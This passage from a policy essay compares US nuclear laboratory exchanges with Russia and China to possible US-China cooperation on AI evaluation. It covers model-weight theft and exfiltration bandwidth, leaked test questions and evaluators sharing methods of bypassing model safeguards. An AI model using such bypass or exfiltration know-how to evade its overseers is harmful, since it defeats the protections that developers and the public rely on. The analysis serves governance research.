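| Material security, test-ban monitoring, export control | US weapons laboratories; CAEP and CIAE | Each side paid for itself | Group from six US agencies; CAEP steering committee | Visits from 1978, mostly through Yang Fujia | Curtis; Hu Side and General Qian Shaojun | 1994–99 | China withdrew during the espionage scandal |
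| Civilian material security | US laboratories; CIAE and civilian agencies | Costs of the Beijing centre shared | Energy Department; China Atomic Energy Authority | Training from 1984 | Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao | From 2005 | Official contact had broken down by 2026 |
| Nuclear terrorism, North Korea | Stanford; CAEP analysts | US foundations, Defense Department for two years | The institutes themselves | Old ties between Hu Side, John Lewis and Hecker | Hu Side | 2014–19 | Pandemic |
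| Science relevant to weapons | Russian weapons institutes; CAEP | Unknown | Unknown | Soviet aid until the late 1950s | Mikhailov | 1992–93 to at least 2020 | None known |

### Danger, standing and money

Fear of theft best explains why the material security work in Russia began, but not why it stopped. In 2014 some Russian sites were still waiting for fences and alarm software, and experts later thought Russia was doing too little about theft by employees. China's plutonium was no safer in February 1999, when the Chinese side postponed the next projects, than it had been during the demonstration near Beijing the previous summer.

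Partners in an exchange may disagree about how serious a danger is. Hecker needed several visits to convince his Chinese colleagues that nuclear terrorism concerned them at all, and the approaching Olympics probably helped as much as his arguments. By 2014 the US government still thought that Russian sites needed American help, but the Russian government either did not think so or would not say so.

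Hecker also stresses whether the partners were equals. The Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas the Chinese would clearly have more to learn. But equality in physics did not prevent resentment about who was paying, and Russia eventually tired of receiving aid. Some of the most unequal relationships lasted. American regulators began teaching their Chinese counterparts in 1981 and were still working with them after the two countries' weapons laboratories had lost all contact. American laboratories also trained CIAE's specialists from 1984, and that relationship supported joint work for decades.

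Inequality between the two sides hurt the exchange in Washington, where critics could say that only China had gained. That belief kept Linton Brooks from calling the old exchange "mutually beneficial" in a letter. In January 2011, American officials signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* for the Beijing training centre, affirming that cooperation on nuclear security "would benefit both countries." The memorandum covered future work with a civilian agency, so the officials did not have to defend the visits of the 1990s.

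Money looks like a stronger explanation. The United States spent more than a billion dollars on Russian sites and paid China nothing, and the Russian work lasted four times as long. American contracts gave Russian institutes a reason to keep cooperating despite disagreements. The Kosovo war angered both Moscow and Beijing in the spring of 1999, but Russian plants were expecting American alarms and spare parts that they could lose if they ended the work.

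The warhead exchange also had American funding, but it lapsed in 2005, when American spending on Russian nuclear security was well above its 1990s level. Funding is also a weaker reason to cooperate once the recipient can pay for the work itself, as Russia could by then. In China, the civilian work continued without American subsidies near the scale of those in Russia. Pacific Forum traces the training centre to an announcement by Presidents Hu Jintao and Obama at the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit, and the two governments shared the cost.

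### Sensitive subjects and strict controls

Within a single exchange, work on less sensitive subjects tended to move faster. The group on external protection of warheads moved ahead of the group on dismantling them, and the attempt to let Americans confirm that Russia was taking warheads apart contributed to the failure of the whole agreement. But less sensitive exchanges did not always last longer. The US–China lab-to-lab program, in which scientists discussed door sensors, wind models and lists of controlled exports, was the shortest of the official exchanges, even though the Russian teams were working inside buildings that held tonnes of plutonium.

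The Chinese program also had the tightest rules. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* points out that elaborate controls were in place throughout. They could not save the program, because the scandal was about a suspected leak from before the program began, and most members of Congress had probably never heard of the controls.

The controls did serve a purpose. If the committee had found that one warhead secret had passed through the program, even the Jeremiah panel would have had trouble recommending further contact. But the controls also limited the laboratories to approved subjects, which unintentionally kept them from following up the physics that interested CAEP's weapons researchers. By 1999 the most influential people at CAEP had little at stake in a program about accounting for nuclear material.

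### Friends among scientists and politicians

Long acquaintance did not protect the Chinese exchange, which started earlier than the Soviet one. Yang Fujia visited Los Alamos in 1978, ten years before American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear explosions, and Harold Agnew had walked through Chinese test tunnels by 1982. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories did not visit each other until 1992.

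Trust between scientists did not save the Russian work either. By 2014 some of the Americans and Russians had known each other for more than twenty years, but both governments controlled visas and stopped them from meeting.

Old friendships mattered more after an official program had collapsed. Brandt and Hecker say their workshops in Beijing built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists, and probably no one without such ties could have persuaded CAEP's analysts to come. These friendships kept the scientists talking, but they did not preserve the measuring instruments or the laboratory visits.

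Support from senior officials was no more reliable a guide to which exchanges lasted. Charles Curtis, who had backed both exchanges, left the Energy Department in 1997, and Mikhailov resigned in 1998. The Russian work slowed but continued for another 16 years. The Chinese exchange quickly gained a new supporter in Ernest Moniz, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became under secretary of energy in 1997. Hecker calls him knowledgeable and influential, but the program was over within two years. Russia ended the security work in December 2014, while Moniz was energy secretary.

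Protection in Congress explains the events of 1999 better than the other explanations. Congress dealt with both exchanges in the same months. Its moratorium on visitors covered Russians as well as Chinese, yet it also appropriated $150 million for securing Russian material in the next fiscal year. Its members had created the Nunn-Lugar program and voted money for it many times. The Chinese program had no basis in law and no prominent defender in Congress, which had already barred the Energy Department from cooperating with China on anything closely related to weapons.

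The Chinese side stopped the visits in February 1999, before Congress had passed any legislation. A friendly committee chairman might have softened the Cox Report but could not have made Beijing send a delegation. Congress also withdrew its support for the Russian work, largely banning new spending in Russia beginning with fiscal year 2015, so the program would have lost its funding even if Moscow had wanted to continue.

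The general state of relations between two governments explains some of these outcomes, but not all. It explains what happened in 2014, and in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But in late 2003, relations with China were unusually good and the weapons laboratories still could not resume their exchange. Good relations gave Brooks the chance to try, but he failed because of two words in a letter.

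### Ding's theory

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when a nuclear state will share technology that makes another state's weapons safer. It often has a motive to share, because a rival's accident or unauthorised launch could start a war. But explaining a safety device may reveal something about the warhead around it, which is a reason to hold back.

How much a state reveals by sharing a weapon-security device depends on the device. A competent engineer needed little more than the idea for the early permissive action links, but the later ones are buried inside the warhead, so the recipient also has to learn how to fit the device to his own weapon, how to test it and what usually goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and he can acquire it only by spending time with people who have it.

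Spending time together is risky for both sides, because the helper may accidentally reveal a design secret and the recipient may expose weaknesses in its own weapons. Each side therefore has to trust the other's scientists to know the limits and respect them. According to Ding, that trust comes from earlier joint work. He concludes that states can share simple safety technology even if their scientists have never worked together, but can share complex technology only if their scientists already cooperate.

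| | Scientists had little history of working together | Scientists already worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Shared: the idea of the coded lock, Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Sharing expected, since it does not depend on trust |
| Complex technology | Withheld: China in the 1990s, Pakistan | Shared: Russia from 1994 |

The Russian work followed roughly the order that Ding describes. Los Alamos and Sarov began with experiments on strong magnetic fields, and specialists from the two countries only later discussed how to remove explosive from a damaged warhead. The Americans hoped to take the same route with China. According to Hecker, Los Alamos proposed in 1997 and 1998 to widen the exchange to include subjects such as environmental science and nuclear waste, so that the two sides could build enough trust to talk about warhead safety.

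RAND similarly concludes from the coded locks that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. However, the 1961–63 transfer is an odd example of this, because the two countries' weapons laboratories had no such record. It is better evidence for the other half of Ding's theory, that a simple idea can be shared without prior contact.

### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans worried that al-Qaeda or sympathisers inside the Pakistani armed forces might get hold of one. In Ding's terms, the motive to cooperate was strong but the ties were weak, because American and Pakistani weapons scientists had almost no history of joint work.

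In November 2007 the New York Times reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material, and training. The administration considered sharing modern permissive action links but decided against it. As Ding's theory predicts, Pakistan received equipment that guards could learn to use on a course, but not the device that engineers would have had to build into a warhead.

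The case has other explanations, though. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not count Pakistan as a nuclear power, so the legal objection to helping with its warheads was much stronger than it had been for China in 1982. The Pakistanis also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. More contact between scientists might have eased that suspicion only slightly, because a Pakistani engineer could trust his American colleague completely and still advise his government against a component he could not take apart and check.

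### Objections to the theory

In all four of Ding's cases, the United States is the country that might make the transfer. Four cases can fill a table with two conditions, each either present or absent. A third condition, such as whether the law allows the transfer, makes eight cells, and at least four must be empty, so nobody can tell from the cases alone whether law or trust made the difference.

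The Chinese case is especially hard to interpret because politics cut it short. The State Department and then Congress had ruled out work on weapons safety before the first joint projects started in 1997, so American and Chinese scientists never reached the point where trust could have persuaded anyone to share a complex device. The refusal is consistent with Ding's explanation that the ties were too weak, but general suspicion of China would have produced the same refusal even if the ties had been strong.

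The two rows of his table may also not be comparable. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange was unclassified, so the Americans could not have used it to give Russia the modern locks that they refused to China and Pakistan. They shared containers, monitoring systems and methods of handling explosives. Some of this was complex, and specialists had to work on it together for years, but it was less secret than a lock buried inside a warhead. That could explain part of the difference in outcome.

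Trust is also hard to separate from motive. In the early 1990s the American government feared what might happen to Soviet weapons and the people who made them. That fear persuaded officials to let the laboratories work together, which built trust, and to share safety methods. Trust and sharing would therefore have appeared together even if neither had caused the other. The Pakistani case helps separate trust from motive, because the United States had a strong motive but did not share its complex technology. However, the law and the fear of a hidden switch could also explain why it didn't.

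Ding may be right that sharing complex technology requires trust, even if trust is not enough to keep the sharing going. The collapse of 2014 is consistent with his claim, but it means that his theory is more useful for predicting what scientists can do in an exchange than for predicting how long their governments will let them do it.

### Chinese and Russian weapons scientists

The cooperation between the Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories is a useful check because the United States had no part in it. Hecker reconstructed its history from Russian publications and remarks by colleagues in both countries, and he dates its start to 1992. That December the two governments signed an agreement on scientific cooperation that did not mention nuclear subjects, and the first technical work he can date took place the following spring.

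In May 1993 a group from Snezhinsk travelled to CAEP's main site at Mianyang to calibrate manganin pressure sensors. Manganin is an alloy of copper, manganese and nickel whose electrical resistance hardly changes with temperature but rises by roughly 2 to 3 per cent for every 10,000 atmospheres of pressure. An experimenter can bury a thin strip of it in a sample, hit the sample with an explosive shock and work out the pressure from the change in resistance. Calibration establishes exactly how much the resistance rises at each pressure, and any error in it carries over into every later measurement. Warhead designers use such experiments to learn how metals behave when explosives compress them.

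That July, Hu Renyu, then head of CAEP, visited Russia at Mikhailov's invitation. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior CAEP official, told Hecker that CAEP was working with the Russians on using explosives to drive fusion experiments. Los Alamos was working with the Russians on the same subject at the time. In 2003 China and Russia held a seminar in China on strategic stability. In June 2020, during the pandemic, CAEP sent medical supplies to Sarov and Snezhinsk with a letter from its president, Liu Cangli, about their long and continuing cooperation.

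Hecker calls this a robust collaboration from the early 1990s to the present. His evidence is good for the first years and thin after that. A polite letter accompanying a gift does not prove that there were joint experiments, and he does not know whether China paid for any of the work. The contact clearly lasted much longer than the American exchange with CAEP, but nobody outside the two countries knows how much work took place between the dates he lists.

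Even this incomplete history does not fit several of the explanations well. The Russians had far more experience of testing, so the partners were no more equal than the Americans and the Chinese. The subjects were closer to weapons design than anything Washington approved. The two weapons programs had been completely separate since the Sino-Soviet split of the late 1950s, yet their scientists were running experiments together within about 18 months of the Soviet Union's collapse. Some older Chinese specialists had worked with Soviet advisers, which may have helped, but this was not the gradual build-up of trust that Ding describes. The case does not refute his theory, which concerns safety devices, but it does suggest that scientists can move quickly into sensitive work when both governments want them to.

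CAEP also got from the Russians the physics cooperation it had wanted from the Americans. Washington had offered cooperation on guarding nuclear material, which was marginal to CAEP's work. Closeness to a laboratory's main work also helps explain why the civilian exchange lasted, since accounting for nuclear material is close to the centre of CIAE's job. By 2014 Washington and Moscow no longer wanted the same kind of work either. But closeness to the laboratories' main work doesn't explain why the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange lapsed, since it was close to the main work of the laboratories on both sides.

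Friendly relations between the two governments may be enough to explain the rest. Moscow and Beijing grew steadily closer after 1992, and Hecker's account mentions no public scandal between them like the one over the Cox Report. Their scientists could have spied on each other, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

### Witnesses who ran the programs

Much of the evidence about these exchanges comes from people who worked in them. Hecker, Prindle, Hsu and Di Capua all worked on the Chinese program, and Hecker had also helped to start the Russian one. Talmadge did not take part, but relied partly on interviews with people who did. Evidence on the civilian work has the same problem. Peterson, Therios and colleagues (2015), who called the cooperation successful in the title of *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, worked for the American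 and Chinese bodies that had carried it out. NTI (2026) plausibly blames strategic competition for derailing official contact, but NTI also hosts the unofficial dialogue that has continued in its place.

The critics had interests too. The Cox committee's Republican majority opposed the China policy of the administration it was investigating. The General Accounting Office, the closest to a neutral observer, sent auditors to Russian sites, where they found both useful equipment and a gate left open all day. Nobody did a comparable audit of the Chinese program.

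Insiders are most believable when they describe the daily work or admit something that hurts their case. Hecker accepts that China obtained warhead secrets by espionage. American veterans of the warhead exchange blamed their own side for losing focus, and their Russian colleagues described the same problem. Prindle published her description of the controls in 1998, before the Cox committee reported, so she could not have been responding to its report.

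Participants' accounts are much less reliable on what would have happened if an exchange had continued. Di Capua wrote in 1999 that the benefits of the Chinese program were only beginning when it stopped. That claim is unsurprising, since the program had held only one demonstration and a few workshops. He may have been right, but there is no way to check.

American participants also saw American mistakes up close but Chinese and Russian decisions only from outside. Talmadge blames the Energy Department for the slowdown in Russia, and Hecker blames Congress and the agencies for the climate of 1999. Both have good evidence for the mistakes, but it was Beijing that broke off the exchange in 1999 and Moscow that ended the security work in 2014. What is known of Beijing's reasons comes largely from what Hu Side chose to tell Hecker. Hu emphasised the humiliation of China's weapons scientists,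 himself included. He may have said less about his government's other reasons for letting the exchange go, such as that China had finished testing in 1996 and was already working with the Russians.

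## How AI evaluation resembles nuclear security work and how it differs

Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", an equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons. In 2020 he directed CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020), a notice of a podcast he took part in that August, lists export controls, AI safety and the difficulty of protecting algorithms and data among his subjects.

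That difficulty affects his own proposal. A warhead's lock worked because the firing signal had to pass through it. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which any powerful enough computer can run. A company can require a password on its own servers, but a thief who copies the file can run the model without it. A real lock would have to protect the copied file too. For example, the company could encrypt the weights and keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that rival states could write common standards for protecting weights while each keeps its own arrangements secret, as countries already do with encryption. This would resemble the American speech of 1962, which shared the idea of the lock but not its wiring.

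A lock like those used on nuclear warheads would keep unauthorised people from running an AI model, but it would not show what the model can do for authorised users. Evaluators try to find that out, so their work is more like measuring a test explosion than locking a warhead.

Matheny's emphasis later moved towards defence. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay he co-wrote, urged the United States and its partners to prepare and proposed an intelligence and defence agenda that went far beyond checking the safety of companies' products. The two positions are compatible, since Washington was rapidly building warheads when it told Moscow about its warhead locks.

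### Plutonium and model weights

If a store loses six kilograms of plutonium, good enough instruments will show the shortfall. Someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so nuclear material accounting is almost useless for detecting the theft. Recovery is also harder, because police can return stolen uranium to the vault, but nobody can be sure of having found every copy of a file.

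Measures for guarding nuclear material apply much better to AI. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits, which a thief could copy out over a connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic from those machines to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days. Rather like the radiation monitors at the exits of Russian plants, the limit gives guards a chance to catch the thief on the way out. A company that serves millions of customers could not set the limit that low, because the model's answers leave by the same route.

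Governments can count chips, though. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several proposals for governments to control advanced chips much as they control uranium, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find it harder to detect hidden chips than hidden uranium. Guarding chips is also not an evaluator's job, and even a complete count would not show where copies of a finished model had gone.

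AI evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. American and Russian specialists could let each other examine their equipment to build confidence in it, because a neutron counter measures plutonium just as well after a rival has seen how it works. If two AI evaluators shared their questions in the same way, they might ruin the test, because the questions could leak and a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model would then score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Bucknall and colleagues cite research showing that overlap between training and test data inflates scores, and they point to early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the questions private.

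### Secrets that belong to companies

American law classified the design of nuclear weapons, and everyone at Los Alamos and Livermore worked under the same rules. But much of what an AI evaluator learns about a model is a trade secret, and the company that owns it decides who may know, keeping it from competitors at home as well as from China. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon may also draw on classified knowledge, so an evaluator could need permission from both the company and the government to discuss it.

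The boundary between sensitive and shareable information also moves. Bucknall and colleagues note that safeguards may look sufficient while nobody regards a technology as sensitive and then prove too weak. Their examples are AI research in the early 2000s and nuclear research before governments made it secret. The scientists who met in 1988 had an advantage because both governments had been classifying the same kinds of facts for decades.

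Those scientists could agree to filter the cable signal because both sides designed warheads and knew what the signal contained. Evaluators usually have not built the models they test, and may not realise that a detail such as a model's speed or the length of its reasoning would help a competitor guess how its maker trained it. Steering visitors away from a secret without explaining it therefore depends on the company's engineers, who would have to mark the limits in advance.

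The nuclear practice of sharing some information with a rival state while keeping it from everyone else would apply almost unchanged to AI evaluation. American and Russian specialists handled weaknesses in storage sites this way. Evaluators could do the same with a method of bypassing a model's safeguards to get instructions for making a pathogen, because it would help a terrorist whichever country had built the model. But the evaluators would have to trust each other not to use the method, and a state can exploit a weakness in its rival's model more easily than it can rob its rival's plutonium store.

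### A refused experiment and an unreleased model

When China declined to study mining blasts with the Americans, the worry was that a better understanding of the rock would let outsiders recalculate the yields of its past nuclear tests. An AI company could similarly worry about revealing a model's score. Suppose the best public model scores 60 on a benchmark, and the best public score has been rising by 10 points a year. If an evaluator reveals that an unreleased model scores 75, a rival learns that its maker is about eighteen months ahead of the public field.

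One number can also help to interpret others. Imagine that scores on a test follow a rule of the same form as the one for seismic waves:

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

Here *S* is the score, *C* is the amount of computing used to train the model, and *a* and *b* are constants. A rival who knows *b* and learns both *S* and *C* for one model can work out *a*, and then estimate *C* for the maker's other models from their published scores. If *b* is 10, a model that scores 15 points higher was trained with about 32 times as much computing, or with better methods that had the same effect. The estimate would be rough, because real scores do not fit the formula this neatly and companies change their methods between models, whereas the rock under Lop Nur stayed the same. It might still interest a government trying to judge how well its export controls on chips were working.

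RAND argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up greatly. On that view, a company with an unreleased model has as good a reason to be guarded as the Chinese testers had.

Evaluation results, however, stay sensitive for much less time than nuclear test data. China's yields were still worth hiding decades after the explosions, but a score on an unreleased model loses most of its value to a rival once the company releases the model and anyone can test it. Evaluators could therefore wait until the release to share scores, which would not have helped the seismologists. A warning about a dangerous ability, though, is most useful before the release.

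Rivals have sometimes handled this kind of problem by agreeing beforehand how much each may see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft or supply its own. Reporting only whether a test score passed an agreed threshold would similarly limit what is revealed, provided that nobody could check the score again against a different threshold. Agreeing on such limits beforehand, as in the information barriers for nuclear warheads, seems to carry over to AI evaluation.

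### Evaluators who do not own the models

The directors of Los Alamos and Sarov ran the institutes that made the warheads, so once their governments gave permission, they could show their own work. An AI evaluator needs access from the company that made the model. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had carried out before its release. The two countries are allies, and OpenAI cooperated. Neither condition would hold if an American evaluator wanted to include a Chinese colleague.

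Hecker's rule for the Russian work was that each side's scientists should win over their own government. Evaluators would also have to win over the companies, which have less to gain from the exchange. Competitors might profit from any information that came out, and customters might blame a company for cooperating with a foreign state. When Americans could not enter a building, the Russian institutes gave written assurances instead. Sarov could do this because it was answering for its own buildings, but an evaluator would be passing on someone else's promise and could not offer such assurances as easily.

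RAND is less worried than some other observers that China has no obvious national evaluator. It wrote in January 2025 that several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work, and that key people at some of them had voiced concern about global risks and supported cooperation. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Americans managed without a single Chinese counterpart, receiving delegations from universities, academies and institutes together. But Hecker points out that the universities employed nuclear scientists who did both civilian and weapons research, and Yang Fujia's link to the weapons program was little known even in China. Civilian and military work are harder to separate in AI, because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

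The nuclear record supports choosing counterparts carefully, but evaluators cannot learn from it how to deal with companies. Governments or their contractors did nearly all the work on both sides, and the American contractors had no commercial interest in keeping Russian or Chinese visitors out.

### When a test can train the model

A specialist can explain a neutron counter to a rival without helping him build a better bomb, because measuring plutonium and designing a warhead are different skills. Testing an AI model and improving it are much more closely related. RAND gives the example of a test of whether a model can help with hacking. Such a test may consist of a set of computer systems to break into and a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. A developer who wants a model that is better at hacking can run it through the same tasks thousands of times and adjust it to repeat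 whatever worked. This is reinforcement learning, a standard training method, and the test supplies the tasks and reliable scoring it needs.

The techniques evaluators use to bring out a model's abilities can also help developers improve models. Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, because a careless test may miss a dangerous ability. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and evaluators adopted the instruction. According to Bucknall and colleagues, developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

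The danger varies a good deal with the subject. Tests of whether a model invents facts or shows bias reveal little of military value. Even a demanding test mostly measures ability, although developers may compete to raise their scores on it. That competition could be welcome if the test rewards safe behaviour. Other safety work can reveal more. RAND mentions interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Efficiency matters most to developers short of chips, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

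RAND also raises the objection that safety assistance may encourage a rival to take more risks, a problem that nuclear planners faced too. American officials feared that coded locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, because its leaders would feel surer of controlling them. Similarly, Chinese commanders who came to trust AI more might use it in weapons before it was reliable enough, or might use it effectively. Washington stopped aid to working Russian nuclear bases in 2003 for a related reason. Nuclear officials could usually deal with the problem by excluding a few places and devices, but in AI it affects much of what evaluators might want to share.

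It is unclear how much withholding such knowledge achieves. RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same things themselves, but argues that a lead of months is still valuable. Hecker goes further in the case of nuclear weapons, and thinks the Soviet Union's withdrawal of help in the late 1950s put China's program on a successful path that it would probably not have found while relying on Moscow. China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Nobody can know how the program would have fared with continued Soviet help, and Soviet advisers had already taught the Chinese a good deal. The dates also offer some support for withholding knowledge, because China still needed about five years after the split to test its first bomb, and anyone who values a lead of months would value five years more.

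### Technical and nontechnical work

RAND suggests limiting the danger of teaching by avoiding technical subjects. Americans and Chinese could instead discuss how to manage risks, what abilities should count as a "red line", how to run a safety institute, and how companies should report incidents. Such talks might still make a rival more confident in deploying AI, but they would generally avoid the most sensitive technical details. The Americans could also learn about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at that time required in some form and American officials were still discussing. An exchange with an obvious American benefit would be easier to defend in Congress than the one that Linton Brooks's colleagues refused to call mutually beneficial.

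But RAND also wants these contacts to build trust for later technical cooperation, and the nuclear record on this is less encouraging. American and Russian weapons scientists came to trust each other by measuring explosions and running experiments together, which is the kind of contact Ding's theory requires. The later unofficial talks with Chinese specialists kept people in touch but led to no joint technical work on weapons. Talking about risk management would be safe, but it might not prepare anyone to share a difficult test.

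Bucknall and colleagues divide the technical work into four areas. Verification means checking claims about a model or its hardware, such as how much computing a company used in training. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared software or computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in each area would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

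| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, unless checking uncovers new properties of a model | Mostly avoidable if both sides check claims they already know | Possible, such as chip designs or data-centre security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal on subjects both sides know | Avoidable by leaving out detailed security matters | No direct harm, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
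| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or hidden flaws in shared software |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible through methods that bring out dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject: likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Low for joint question sets, higher for joint testing |

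Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They add that rivals need not avoid evaluations, and they think basic research on the theory of testing is less likely to leak anything sensitive about current models. They did not weigh the benefits of each area, so a low risk in their assessment does not mean the work is worth doing.

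Nuclear history supports the good rating for protocols but offers much less support for verification. The English-Chinese glossary revealed nothing about either country's facilities, and people who cannot agree on what an incident is will not learn much from each other's reports. China refused the joint verification study of mining blasts, and the attempt to let Americans confirm that Russia was dismantling warheads helped to end the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that inspectors might learn more than they should. They propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would help against sabotage but would not reassure a government that had something to hide about what was being checked.

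### Years of trust and models that last months

More than seven years passed between the first proposal for American and Russian specialists to discuss dismantling warheads and their first formal workshop on it. The delay was frustrating but did not make the subject obsolete, because warheads stay in service for decades. If two AI evaluators took that long to agree on testing a particular model, nobody would be using it by the time they began, because AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI, for example, had moved on from o1 within a year of the joint American and British test.

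Evaluation scores soon go out of date, and a test lasts only until models become too good for it, but rules about who may see what, or a common way of describing an incident, could remain useful for years. The Russian work shows why these are worth settling early. Los Alamos and Sarov signed their umbrella contract before they had permission to work on material security, so once permission came they could agree on particular projects within weeks. An exchange on AI would need to agree on projects just as quickly.

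The Manhattan Project offers another reason for rivals to establish contact before the technology becomes more dangerous. Ord, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, found that Soviet spies obtained the project's key ideas despite the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that the leading AI developer could not count on a long enough lead to leave its safety work until the end, because rivals would be close behind. His argument is about safety research, but it also applies to contact between rivals, who would have little time to get to know each other after one of them had built something alarming.

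### The critics and the reply

National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits the number of models, but a weaker one against the laboratory exchanges, which capped nothing. American and Chinese scientists could build a model plutonium store together without any agreement on how many warheads either country should have. The point about general-purpose technology does apply, though, because a better vault lock helps a country guard its plutonium and do little else, while a more reliable AI model could help its whole economy and its army.

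Other critics whom Hatz reviews stress that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, AI changes quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and no comparable event has occurred for AI. However, Chinese specialists helped protect the Olympic sites from nuclear terrorism even though no such attack had occurred.

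*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a different criticism, that advocates of racing China use the arms-race comparison selectively. During the Cold War, American nuclear researchers developed the first formal methods for analysing the risks of powerful technologies and set limits on how much risk was acceptable. The paper argues that these advocates now use the comparison to justify abandoning those methods.

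Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. Nuclear history gives scholars concepts such as deterrence and makes ambitious proposals seem less outlandish, and scholars can learn from its failures. Her example of a failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account in the review because it seemed to lock in American dominance. The Chinese government could easily see an American safety test that Chinese companies had to pass in the same way.

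The reply is reasonable, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, because a nuclear policy counts as a lesson whether it would work for AI or fail. A policymaker who wants to know whether an exchange would be safe needs more than this. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so people who reject the comparison are less likely to appear among the 43. She searched only for publications in English, which probably excluded most Chinese scholarship.

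Most of the works in her review deal with the 1940s, deterrence, arms treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the regulation of nuclear power. Of the works she describes, only Ding's examines safety cooperation between weapons scientists from rival states. The debate over the nuclear analogy has therefore mostly been about inspectors and treaties. Critics have good arguments against an atomic energy agency for AI, but those arguments do not settle whether a few evaluators could usefully work together.

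## How a limited exchange between American and Chinese AI evaluators could run

On 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Swapping testing practices is close to what a limited exchange between evaluators would do. But these talks grew out of a trade negotiation, and it is unclear what part the evaluators will play.

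### Official contact at the end of 2026

Government evaluators already compare methods through a network that does not include China. The United States convened it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom as the other founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested the same models separately and then compared their results.

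Contact with China has gone through the two presidents and their trade negotiators. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. The first round took place in the United States in September as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced the incident channel. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November.

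udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it decided.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. In public, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

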